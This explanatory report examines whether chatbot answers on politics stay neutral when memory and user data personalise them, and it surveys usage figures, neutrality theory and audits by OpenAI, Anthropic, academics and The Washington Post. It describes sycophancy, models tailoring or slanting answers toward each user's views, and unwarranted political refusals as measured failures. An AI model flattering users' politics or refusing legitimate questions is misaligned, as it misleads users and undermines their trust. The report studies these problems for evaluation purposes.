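# Political neutrality of language model answers when responses are personalised: definitions and audits

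## How a chatbot's political answers come to depend on who asks

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. The big chatbots now keep some information about their users and draw on it in later replies. Personalisation is any change in an answer that comes from what the system has stored or infers about the user. This is usually welcome when someone wants dinner recipes, but it is harder to judge when the question is political. Suppose that two users, Ana and Ben, have past chats that suggest opposite politics, and that both ask "Should the minimum wage be raised?" If the chatbot gives them different answers, it is not obvious whether either answer, or both, could count as neutral, or what standard to measure them against.

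Researchers have studied the problem mainly in the United States, sorting users into Democrats and Republicans. Their results may not apply well to countries with several large parties.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many American adults ask chatbots about politics range from under a tenth to nearly half. At the low end, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots to find information about that year's midterm elections. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, a few weeks before the vote. A local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that this is 15% of chatbot users, and that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those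 using chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which works out at roughly 3% of all adults.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares Pew's 8% with a high-end figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the gap to how the question is asked. Other surveys make that explanation plausible. Pew asked about current use and a single election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in April about using chatbots to learn about politics in general, and 56% answered "never". That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally, which is close to the 40% figure.

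Estimates of chatbot use also depend on the cut-off for frequency. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, from 2025, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the total is 9% without the rare users and 25% with them. Estimates also depend on whom the pollster counts, and when. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* gives 15%, but that is the share of registered voters who, in May, planned to seek political information from chatbots.

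Some figures also include AI-written search results, which many people read without seeking out a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search pages, while 13% used chatbots to get news. In Britain, one adult in five used a chatbot or an AI search service for election information, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans using chatbots for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Probably a small minority of Americans deliberately consulted a chatbot about the midterms, and a much larger share occasionally comes across AI-written political text.

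### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, partly at random, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

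A chatbot's answers to the same question differ from run to run, and early word choices influence the rest of each answer. An answer that happens to open with workers' pay, for example, will tend to stay on that subject. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, therefore treats each run of a system as one draw from a distribution and repeats every run. A difference between the answers two users receive is evidence of personalisation only if it is larger than the difference between repeated answers to the same user.

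An ordinary chatbot uses the same model parameters for Ana and Ben, so it can personalise its answers only through information about them in x, alongside the question. A user signal is any information about the user that reaches the model in this way, such as a stated party affiliation, a stored note or a revealing choice of words.

A signal about a user's politics can change a chatbot's answer about wages partly because of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. In that writing, people who mention union meetings say different things about the minimum wage than people who mention payroll costs, and the model learns the association.

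A later stage, training on human preferences, probably adds to the effect. In its standard form, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a score r so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Raters often prefer accurate and clear answers, but people also tend to like being agreed with, and a score fitted to their choices reflects both preferences. Researchers call the resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Hagar notes, citing earlier experiments, that stored memories can increase it, just as explicit prompts can.

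Besides sycophancy, answers can depend on who asks because developers want chatbots to use the information they have stored about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, describes tests that reward the model for correctly using relevant facts about the user. If Ben runs a restaurant, an answer that dwells on restaurant payrolls could be flattery or an attempt to be relevant, and it is hard to tell which from the text alone.

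### The channels

The most basic way a chatbot's answer comes to depend on who asks is through the wording of the question, which involves no stored data. "Should employers have to pay a living wage?" and "Should Washington push up labour costs for small firms?" concern the same policy, but each wording reveals something about the person asking.

A chatbot's answers can also depend on what the user says in the conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a self-described liberal Democrat asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, where she hoped to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. The user had asked for advice from one side, which is very different from a chatbot leaning that way unasked.

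The remaining channels carry information from one conversation to the next. Custom instructions are text that users write in the settings about themselves or how the chatbot should reply. They apply to every chat. Saved memories are short notes about the user. ChatGPT has had them since April 2024. At first, it wrote them only during a conversation and mostly in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember something.

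The prompts that led ChatGPT to save a note were not always predictable. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up new ChatGPT accounts and tried to get political views stored in them. They typed plain statements of opinion up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. They then switched to discussion, giving reasons and answering its follow-up questions, and after eight prompts it stored a note several lines long that began "Strongly supports abortion rights". ChatGPT then saved the bare statement "I support DEI programs" at the first attempt in a new chat. For the Republican persona, eleven prompts in favour of gun rights produced no note.

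Those experiments used an older system. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats without users having to ask it to remember them, through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The 2026 version compiles a description of the user from many conversations and updates it over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" later becomes "went to Singapore". OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States, with free users to follow within weeks. The company's examples cover camera equipment, travel and takeaway food, and it sets out no separate rule for political views. A user who has never named a party may still have given many hints about their politics over two years of chats.

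Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it may use the name on the account.

The harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools, sits between the store and the model. Hagar separates four steps: what records exist, which of them the harness retrieves for this question, how it renders them as text, and how it delivers that text. The harness can put the text in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) or in a message placed ahead of the user's own and hidden from the user's screen. So Ben's six words about the minimum wage might reach the model below a line about his restaurant and his complaints about payroll taxes. ChatGPT may also use stored details to formulate its web searches, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, so Ana and Ben could get answers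 based on different search results.

### What a user can see and switch off

ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot in the United States. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults use it, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. ChatGPT's controls vary somewhat by plan and region, and they cover some channels much better than others.

| Channel | What the user can see | How the user can stop it |
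|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Everything | Only by rephrasing |
| Earlier statements in the chat | Everything | Start a new chat, with memory off |
| Custom instructions | The full text | Delete the text, or open an unpersonalised temporary chat |
| Saved memories | A list of notes | Delete notes, or switch the feature off |
| Past chats | A high-level summary, with gaps | Switch off memory or the chat-history setting |
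| Files and connected apps | Sometimes a source listed under the answer | Delete the file, or disconnect the app |
| Account name | The name itself | Switch off the chat-history setting |
| Rough location and usage data | No entry in the memory summary is guaranteed | Memory settings may not remove them |

OpenAI states that the memory summary leaves out some details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Ana therefore cannot confirm from either screen that her politics played no part. These gaps matter more for political answers than for restaurant tips. If she deletes the chat in which she talked about a rally, a saved memory made from that chat can remain. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original chat or file. Switching memory off leaves old chats in the history, and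 ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she switches it back on.

The least personalised setting is a temporary chat marked "Unpersonalized", which ignores memories and custom instructions and which the user has to choose before the conversation starts. Even then, OpenAI reserves limited use of this context for rare, high-risk safety situations. The Center for Information Technology Policy reports that with memory disabled, a model can often still receive the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. OpenAI's help page describes a narrower practice, in which use of the account name depends on the chat-history setting. If the Center is right, comparing answers with memory on and off measures the effect of memory but misses any effect of the user's name or home state.

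### Two answers about the minimum wage

Suppose Ana has used her chatbot to draft a flyer for a tenants' union and to read up on strike law. Ben has used his to plan shifts at his restaurant and to write a letter to a newspaper opposing a new county tax. Neither has mentioned a political party to the chatbot.

The chatbot might open its answer to Ana with the number of low-paid workers who would get a raise, and cite a research institute close to the unions. It might mention possible job losses only near the end, as a risk that a gradual increase can limit, and conclude that a phased rise is reasonable.

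Ben's answer might open with what a higher minimum wage costs small employers in cheaper regions and cite a business federation's survey. It might then give one sentence to the gain for low-paid workers and close by suggesting that the states should decide.

The two answers differ in which facts they include, the order and emphasis they give them, the sources they use and what they recommend. Every factual sentence in both could still be true, so a fact-checker who saw only one answer might find nothing to correct.

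The default answer is the one the chatbot gives when it has been told nothing about the user. Slant is how far an answer favours one political side, written as a signed number on a stated scale. The Princeton researchers, for example, had answers scored from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The baseline is the point on the scale where slant counts as zero.

The default answer and the baseline are easy to confuse. Suppose Ana's answer scores −1, Ben's +1 and the default answer −0.5. The default answer then has a slant, even though no user signal shaped it. If the baseline is instead set at −0.5 on the old scale, Ana's answer scores −0.5, Ben's +1.5 and the default answer 0. The gap between Ana and Ben is 2 points either way. One can therefore measure how much answers differ between users without agreeing on what neutral means, but one cannot call any single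 answer neutral without choosing a baseline.

An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs by someone who controls or records the inputs. Some auditors create accounts that differ in a single attribute, or run the model in their own test harness, where they can change one memory and hold the rest fixed. Others study real accounts. Just before the midterms, the Center for Information Technology Policy did this with 160 ChatGPT users and found a small shift toward each user's own party when memory was on. In many audits of political content, the auditors instead sent questions to the model through the programming interface that companies offer to developers, with no user history attached. They therefore learned about something close to the default answer, but little about what Ana or Ben would read.

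## Neutrality judged by the text of an answer

Whether the chatbot's answer to Ben about the minimum wage counts as neutral depends on whether we look at the developer's reasons for building the chatbot that way, the answer's effect on Ben, or how well the answer serves each side of the dispute. Political philosophers have debated for decades which of these standards to use, usually when judging governments.

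### Intention, effect and treatment

In John Rawls's version of neutrality of intention, the state must do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of right, wrong and the good life (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, 2025). A closely related idea, neutrality of justification, permits a policy only if the case for it does not assume that one way of life is better than another. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in 1989 that liberals such as Rawls meant neutrality of justification, which he contrasted with neutrality of consequences.

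Neutrality of effect is about results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described being neutral as helping or hindering the contending parties equally. Neutrality of treatment, which Alan Patten defended in the 2010s, is about what each side receives. A government treats two religions neutrally if it gives both the same kinds of help and puts the same obstacles in their way, even if one then wins more converts.

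An ordinary answer can be neutral under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a developer tells its model to follow the most-cited economic research, without meaning to help either party, and the default answer has three paragraphs on higher pay and one line on lost jobs. That answer is neutral in intention but not in treatment. The developer then revises it so that each side gets two arguments of similar quality. If most readers already knew the case for higher pay but had never heard that employers may respond by cutting hours, the new answer will probably move them toward Ben's view. It is neutral in treatment but not in effect. To cancel the effect, the developer would have to weaken the case against a rise, which would make the treatment unequal again.

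Another reason not to aim at zero effect is that a model trained to leave people's beliefs alone would lie to stop them changing their minds, as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Stray prefers to judge an answer by whether opposing sides approve of it equally.

The personalised answers to Ana and Ben are harder to classify. The developer may only have wanted to be useful to a tenants' organiser and a restaurant owner. Each side gets one friendly answer, so treatment looks equal across the pair, but within each answer one side gets much less than the other. Anyone who uses a treatment standard has to say whether it applies to single answers or sets of them.

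Outsiders cannot tell a developer's intentions from an answer, and measuring an answer's effects requires an experiment on readers. The text gives more evidence of how the answer treats each side, such as the number, strength and tone of the arguments each side gets. The tests described below all measure some form of this treatment.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Four of their premises come from political theory and two concern language models:

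1. Every answer on a political topic takes some position. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
2. No point on the political spectrum is neutral. Moderate views lie between left and right, and they are political views too.
3. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
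5. Models learn from human text and human ratings, which are biased, sometimes deliberately.
6. Models produce text partly at random, so even one that is neutral on average will sometimes give a biased answer.

The point about tolerance and civility is plausible but proves little, because Ana and Ben, who disagree about wages, can both want a civil answer. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept such values.

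The claim that the middle is also a position is right about recommendations. If one party wants a minimum wage of $15 an hour and the other wants $7, a chatbot that recommends $11 has taken a third position, while one that sets out the case for each figure has recommended nothing. The claim causes more trouble when answers are scored on a numerical scale, because someone has to decide where to put zero.

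The claim that silence helps the stronger side is about effects. If chatbots refuse to discuss the minimum wage, the law stays as it is, which suits people who like the law. A developer who cares about equal treatment can reply that Ana and Ben got the same refusal. The premise about confirmation is weaker still, since failing to verify something does not show that it is absent, and anyone can check for equal treatment by reading the answers.

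The two premises about language models describe an engineering problem. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that recent methods have reduced bias along specific dimensions. Randomness rules out neutrality only if every answer must be perfectly balanced. A sensible standard would allow small deviations that average out.

The argument seems to show only that no answer can be neutral in every sense and toward every value at once, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title. Anyone who calls an answer neutral therefore has to say in which sense. Fisher and colleagues reach a fairly similar conclusion. They take from Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways of approximating it.

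### Eight approximations

The proposals apply to a single answer, to one system's behaviour across many answers, or to all the AI systems in use.

| Level | Approximation | Applied to the minimum wage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side is itself biased |
| Answer | Avoidance | It states the current minimum wage and stops | Stating the figure can look like endorsing it |
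| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all reasonable views | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slanted content can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Ana and Ben get much the same answer | No tailoring, even where it would help |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that mirrors their own politics | It may entrench what users already believe |
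| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The model can still sway users who know about them |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Most models in early 2025 leaned the same way |

Two of the system-level proposals, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two different sets of information about the user. A chatbot can satisfy this and still give everybody the same left-leaning answer. Reflective neutrality instead matches the model's bias to the user's, so the answers to Ana and Ben would satisfy it but not uniform neutrality.

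The name "reflective neutrality" comes from therapists, who repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. The analogy is strained because a therapist who repeats a thought adds no arguments for it, whereas Ben's chatbot found him a business federation's survey. In their comparison, Fisher and colleagues mark reflective neutrality down on fairness and safety, and uniform neutrality only on user agency.

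They also tested which single-answer approximations models were using in early 2025. On 150 opinion questions, each rephrased in 20 ways, GPT-4o set out several views 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it in about 21% of answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and its labels matched those of human checkers on only 75% of a small sample.

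### OpenAI's five axes

Researchers used to measure political bias mostly with multiple-choice quizzes, such as the Political Compass. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which defines neutrality through the approval of opposing sides, notes that nobody has argued that a score of zero on such a quiz is neutral. Developers now prefer to score open-ended answers.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The five prompts on each topic are written to be charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative prompt begins with "Our country is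 being invaded".

A judge model, meaning a language model that scores the answers of another, then looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's view in political terms, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation*: taking up the user's stance and amplifying it.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
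- *Asymmetric coverage*: stressing one side or omitting others where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for just one.
- *Political refusals*: declining a political question without a valid reason.

The judge model scores each kind and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. These scores are hard to interpret in isolation because even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero. Comparing prompts is more informative. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

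The score's main limitation for studying personalisation is that it has no sign, so it doesn't show which side an answer favours. If Ana's answer leaves out employers and Ben's leaves out workers, both might score 0.3 for asymmetric coverage. A model that leans left with everyone could get the same average as one that leans toward each user's own politics. The escalation axis detects some of this tailoring, but only when the user's politics show in the prompt.

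OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and code, so the share of political responses that show bias could be higher. It could be up to 1% if one response in 100 is political, or up to 10% if one in 1,000 is. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The evaluation excludes answers that depend on web search.

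### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares two answers at a time. The model gets a pair of requests on one topic from opposing sides, such as an essay for raising the minimum wage and an essay against. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with nine types of task that ranged from formal essays to funny stories. Its main judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored three things:

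- *Even-handedness*: whether both requests got help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether an answer acknowledged the other side, through caveats such as "however" or by presenting its views. This is roughly a measure of hedging.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declined the request.

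Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Differences in set-up may partly explain the gap between GPT-5 and the leaders. Claude and Grok ran with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 ran without one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. However, Gemini also ran without a system prompt and scored highest.

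Hedging was a poor indicator of even-handedness. Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% and 31% of answers, yet their even-handedness scores were 30 points apart. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Individual verdicts depended somewhat on the choice of judge. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness gradings, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude put more weight on comparable substance and presentation.

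Two one-sided essays of equal quality pass this test, as they should when users have asked for one-sided essays. The test is less suitable for personalised answers to a neutral question, because a chatbot that agrees with every user can still score highly. If it gave Ana an excellent case for raising the minimum wage and Ben an equally good case against, the two answers would count as even-handed, although neither user had read the other side.

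Anthropic still tests for political even-handedness and has a section on it in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Newer scores for a wide range of models come from outside the company. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic-style grading to 11 models from nine developers, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. Of 12,318 pairs, 14.5% were not even-handed. Pass rates were lowest for gender, immigration and climate change, at 60% to 75%, and all 11 models favoured the same side on these topics. When three judge models graded the same pairs, their overall pass rates ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but the worst topics and the direction of the bias were the same for all three, so the pattern across topics is probably more trustworthy than any single percentage.

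### Coverage of reasonable views

Comparing two sides works badly when a question has more than two. On the minimum wage, for example, some people want a high national rate, others a slow rise, others a separate rate for each state, and a few want no minimum. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposed that a model could set out the whole spectrum of reasonable responses. It called this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in public debate.

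Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a number. If W(x) is the set of reasonable views on question x, then

coverage = (number of views in W(x) that the answer represents) / (number of views in W(x))

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A perfect score is 1.

To find out which views exist, one study recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4.

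On gun control, for example, the procedure produced six viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it, and the same answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Taking the best answer from any of the eight for each viewpoint would give only 0.69. On the weighted version, satisfying only the largest group on every question would give a score of 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that, so most of the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them.

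Models with higher coverage also tended to look more slanted to human raters in an earlier study (r = −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views, and that an answer full of distinct views can seem biased.

Coverage can be inflated. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can appear more pluralistic simply by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. The OvertonScore has no penalty for this. It also has no penalty for giving one view five paragraphs and another a single sentence, except through lower ratings from the group whose view got less space.

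### The Washington Post audit

In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six AI models and sorted the answers by the arguments they contained: only left-leaning, only right-leaning, or both. It labelled 180 answers, 30 per model. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

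The Post had told the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the test on two of the models, removing these conditions step by step. It also drops questions that do not divide the parties, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. It keeps a question only if at least 30% of Democrats take the left-leaning side and at least 30% of Republicans take the right-leaning side.

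| Share of left-only answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, contested questions only | 16% | 0% |

The replication used models instead of people as judges, but one of these models matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers, so the labelling is unlikely to explain the drop. The instructions seem to matter partly because a thirty-word answer has little room for a second side. The Post also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the word "essay" may have prompted them to argue for one position, though the measured effect was within the margin of error.

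The audit is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations, where hardly anyone sets a 30-word limit, but better evidence about short answers, which people sometimes want.

### Why counting arguments and grading tone can rank models differently

Counting one-sided answers and averaging slant can rank the same two chatbots differently. For example, one chatbot might present both sides of ten questions but recommend the left-leaning policy each time. Another might present both sides of six questions without recommending anything, and give two left-only and two right-only answers to the other four. Counting one-sided answers ranks the first chatbot as more neutral, with none against four. Averaging the slant of each answer ranks the second as more neutral, because its left-only and right-only answers cancel out, while the first leans left every time.

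The LessWrong replication graded the answers to the contested questions a second time, for any preference between the sides. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 16% were left-only, but 73% showed at least some leftward preference. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0% and 30%. Most of the lean was mild. A third grading, which took account of evidence, framing and final recommendations, classed 11% of GPT-5.5's answers as solidly left and none of Claude's.

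The order of those two models stayed the same, but other comparisons reverse. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers collected about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish issues and compared the stance of each text with the parties' positions. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts, while Grok was the outlier, especially on migration, crime and gender (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). In the Post's audit, by contrast, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of left-only answers and Grok the second lowest.

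The countries, the tasks and perhaps the model versions differed, so no single cause explains the reversal. The choice of statistic may explain part of it. A left-only share leaves out right-only answers, and Grok gave more of those than any other model in the Post's audit.

### Prompts without a user profile

All these tests score answers to prompts, usually without any information about the user. The wording of OpenAI's charged questions and Anthropic's opposing requests does provide one signal about the user, and it can have a large effect. Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages and placed these on a line between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences between passages on the same topic, from the same model and in the same language, made up 88% of the variation and came mainly from how the prompt was phrased. Of the remaining, systematic variation,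 62% was related to the language of the prompt and only 12% to the choice of model.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) tests how a more direct signal, the user's own belief, affects a model's answers. It compares the answers with the range of claims people make in real discussions. The answers covered less of that range when the model was given the user's belief.

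## Neutrality judged by the approval of opposing sides

In tests of an answer's text, a company, a researcher or a judge model decides what counts as equal treatment. Another approach is to show the answer to people who disagree about the issue and ask what they think of it. Ana and Ben might both accept that an answer about the minimum wage treated their side fairly, even if they never agree about the policy.

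### Perceived slant

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth College and Stanford University, put 30 contested political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers to Americans in pairs, without the models' names. 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents said which answer in each pair was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then in which direction, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. A model's perceived slant is the average of these judgments of its answers.

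Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, both groups rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Negative scores indicate a lean toward the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents perceived a Democratic lean on 27 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents perceived no lean on 21 topics.

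The agreement between the parties is the most informative part of these results. If people simply called any answer they disliked biased, Democrats would have reported a lean to the right. The ranking of companies is less stable. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that xAI's Grok had the largest leftward slant in a later run, which used models released by late summer 2025.

The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people rated them less biased and higher in quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

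Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted, which suggests to Hall that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their views. That conclusion may overstate their preference for neutrality, because readers are less likely to call an answer slanted when they agree with it.

### Maximum equal approval

An answer can have no perceived slant and still be useless. If a chatbot declined to discuss the minimum wage, Ana and Ben might both say it favoured nobody. Stray's proposed standard, maximum equal approval, therefore requires that opposing sides approve of the answer equally and as much as possible.

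Stray modelled the idea on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. In Stray's original version, people on each side say whether an answer "fairly includes their perspective". Ben can say yes even if he would prefer an answer that left out Ana's side.

The reasoning behind the standard starts from what neutrality is for. Mediators try to be neutral so that both parties keep trusting them, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* argues that society likewise benefits from some AI systems that opposing groups all trust. Its formal definition takes a question x and a possible answer y, and writes the approval of the two sides as s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y), each between 0 and 1. The Pareto frontier, P(x), is the set of answers that nobody can improve on for one side without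 making them worse for the other. An answer is off the frontier if some alternative has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The neutral answer is then

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose a developer has four candidate answers about the minimum wage and surveys people on each side. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate answer | Ana's side (s₁) | Ben's side (s₂) | Difference | On the frontier |
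|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for a rise | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Case against a rise | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Both cases, equal space | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | No |

The refusal has the smallest difference, but both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases, so the refusal is off the frontier. Of the three remaining answers, the one that gives both cases has the smallest difference and meets the standard. If nobody had written that answer, the case against a rise would have met the standard with a difference of 0.26. The method finds the most neutral of the answers someone has tried, and that answer may not be very neutral.

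This problem should disappear with an unlimited supply of candidate answers. Along the frontier, any change that raises one side's approval lowers the other's, so s₁ − s₂ always increases as one moves toward answers that Ana's side prefers. The two scores can therefore be equal at no more than one point. If small changes in wording produce small changes in approval, and some answers favour each side, the scores will be equal at exactly one point. Maximising the lower of the two scores would select the same answer.

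### The PARETO study

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also tested the standard on 7,434 Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. The researchers chose 20 issues on which values divide the public, including abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions that ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Almost all the questions came from Reddit posts. They then generated eight answers to each question, 1,600 in total.

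Five of the eight answers were default responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: an argument for the policy, an argument against it, and a balanced answer. To make the balanced answer, it shortened the two arguments to paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers varied which argument came first.

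Each participant stated a position on four randomly chosen issues, read one answer on each, and rated it without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was agreement with "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". A rating of "agree" counted as 0.75, and none of the averages below is higher.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to the standard |
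|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
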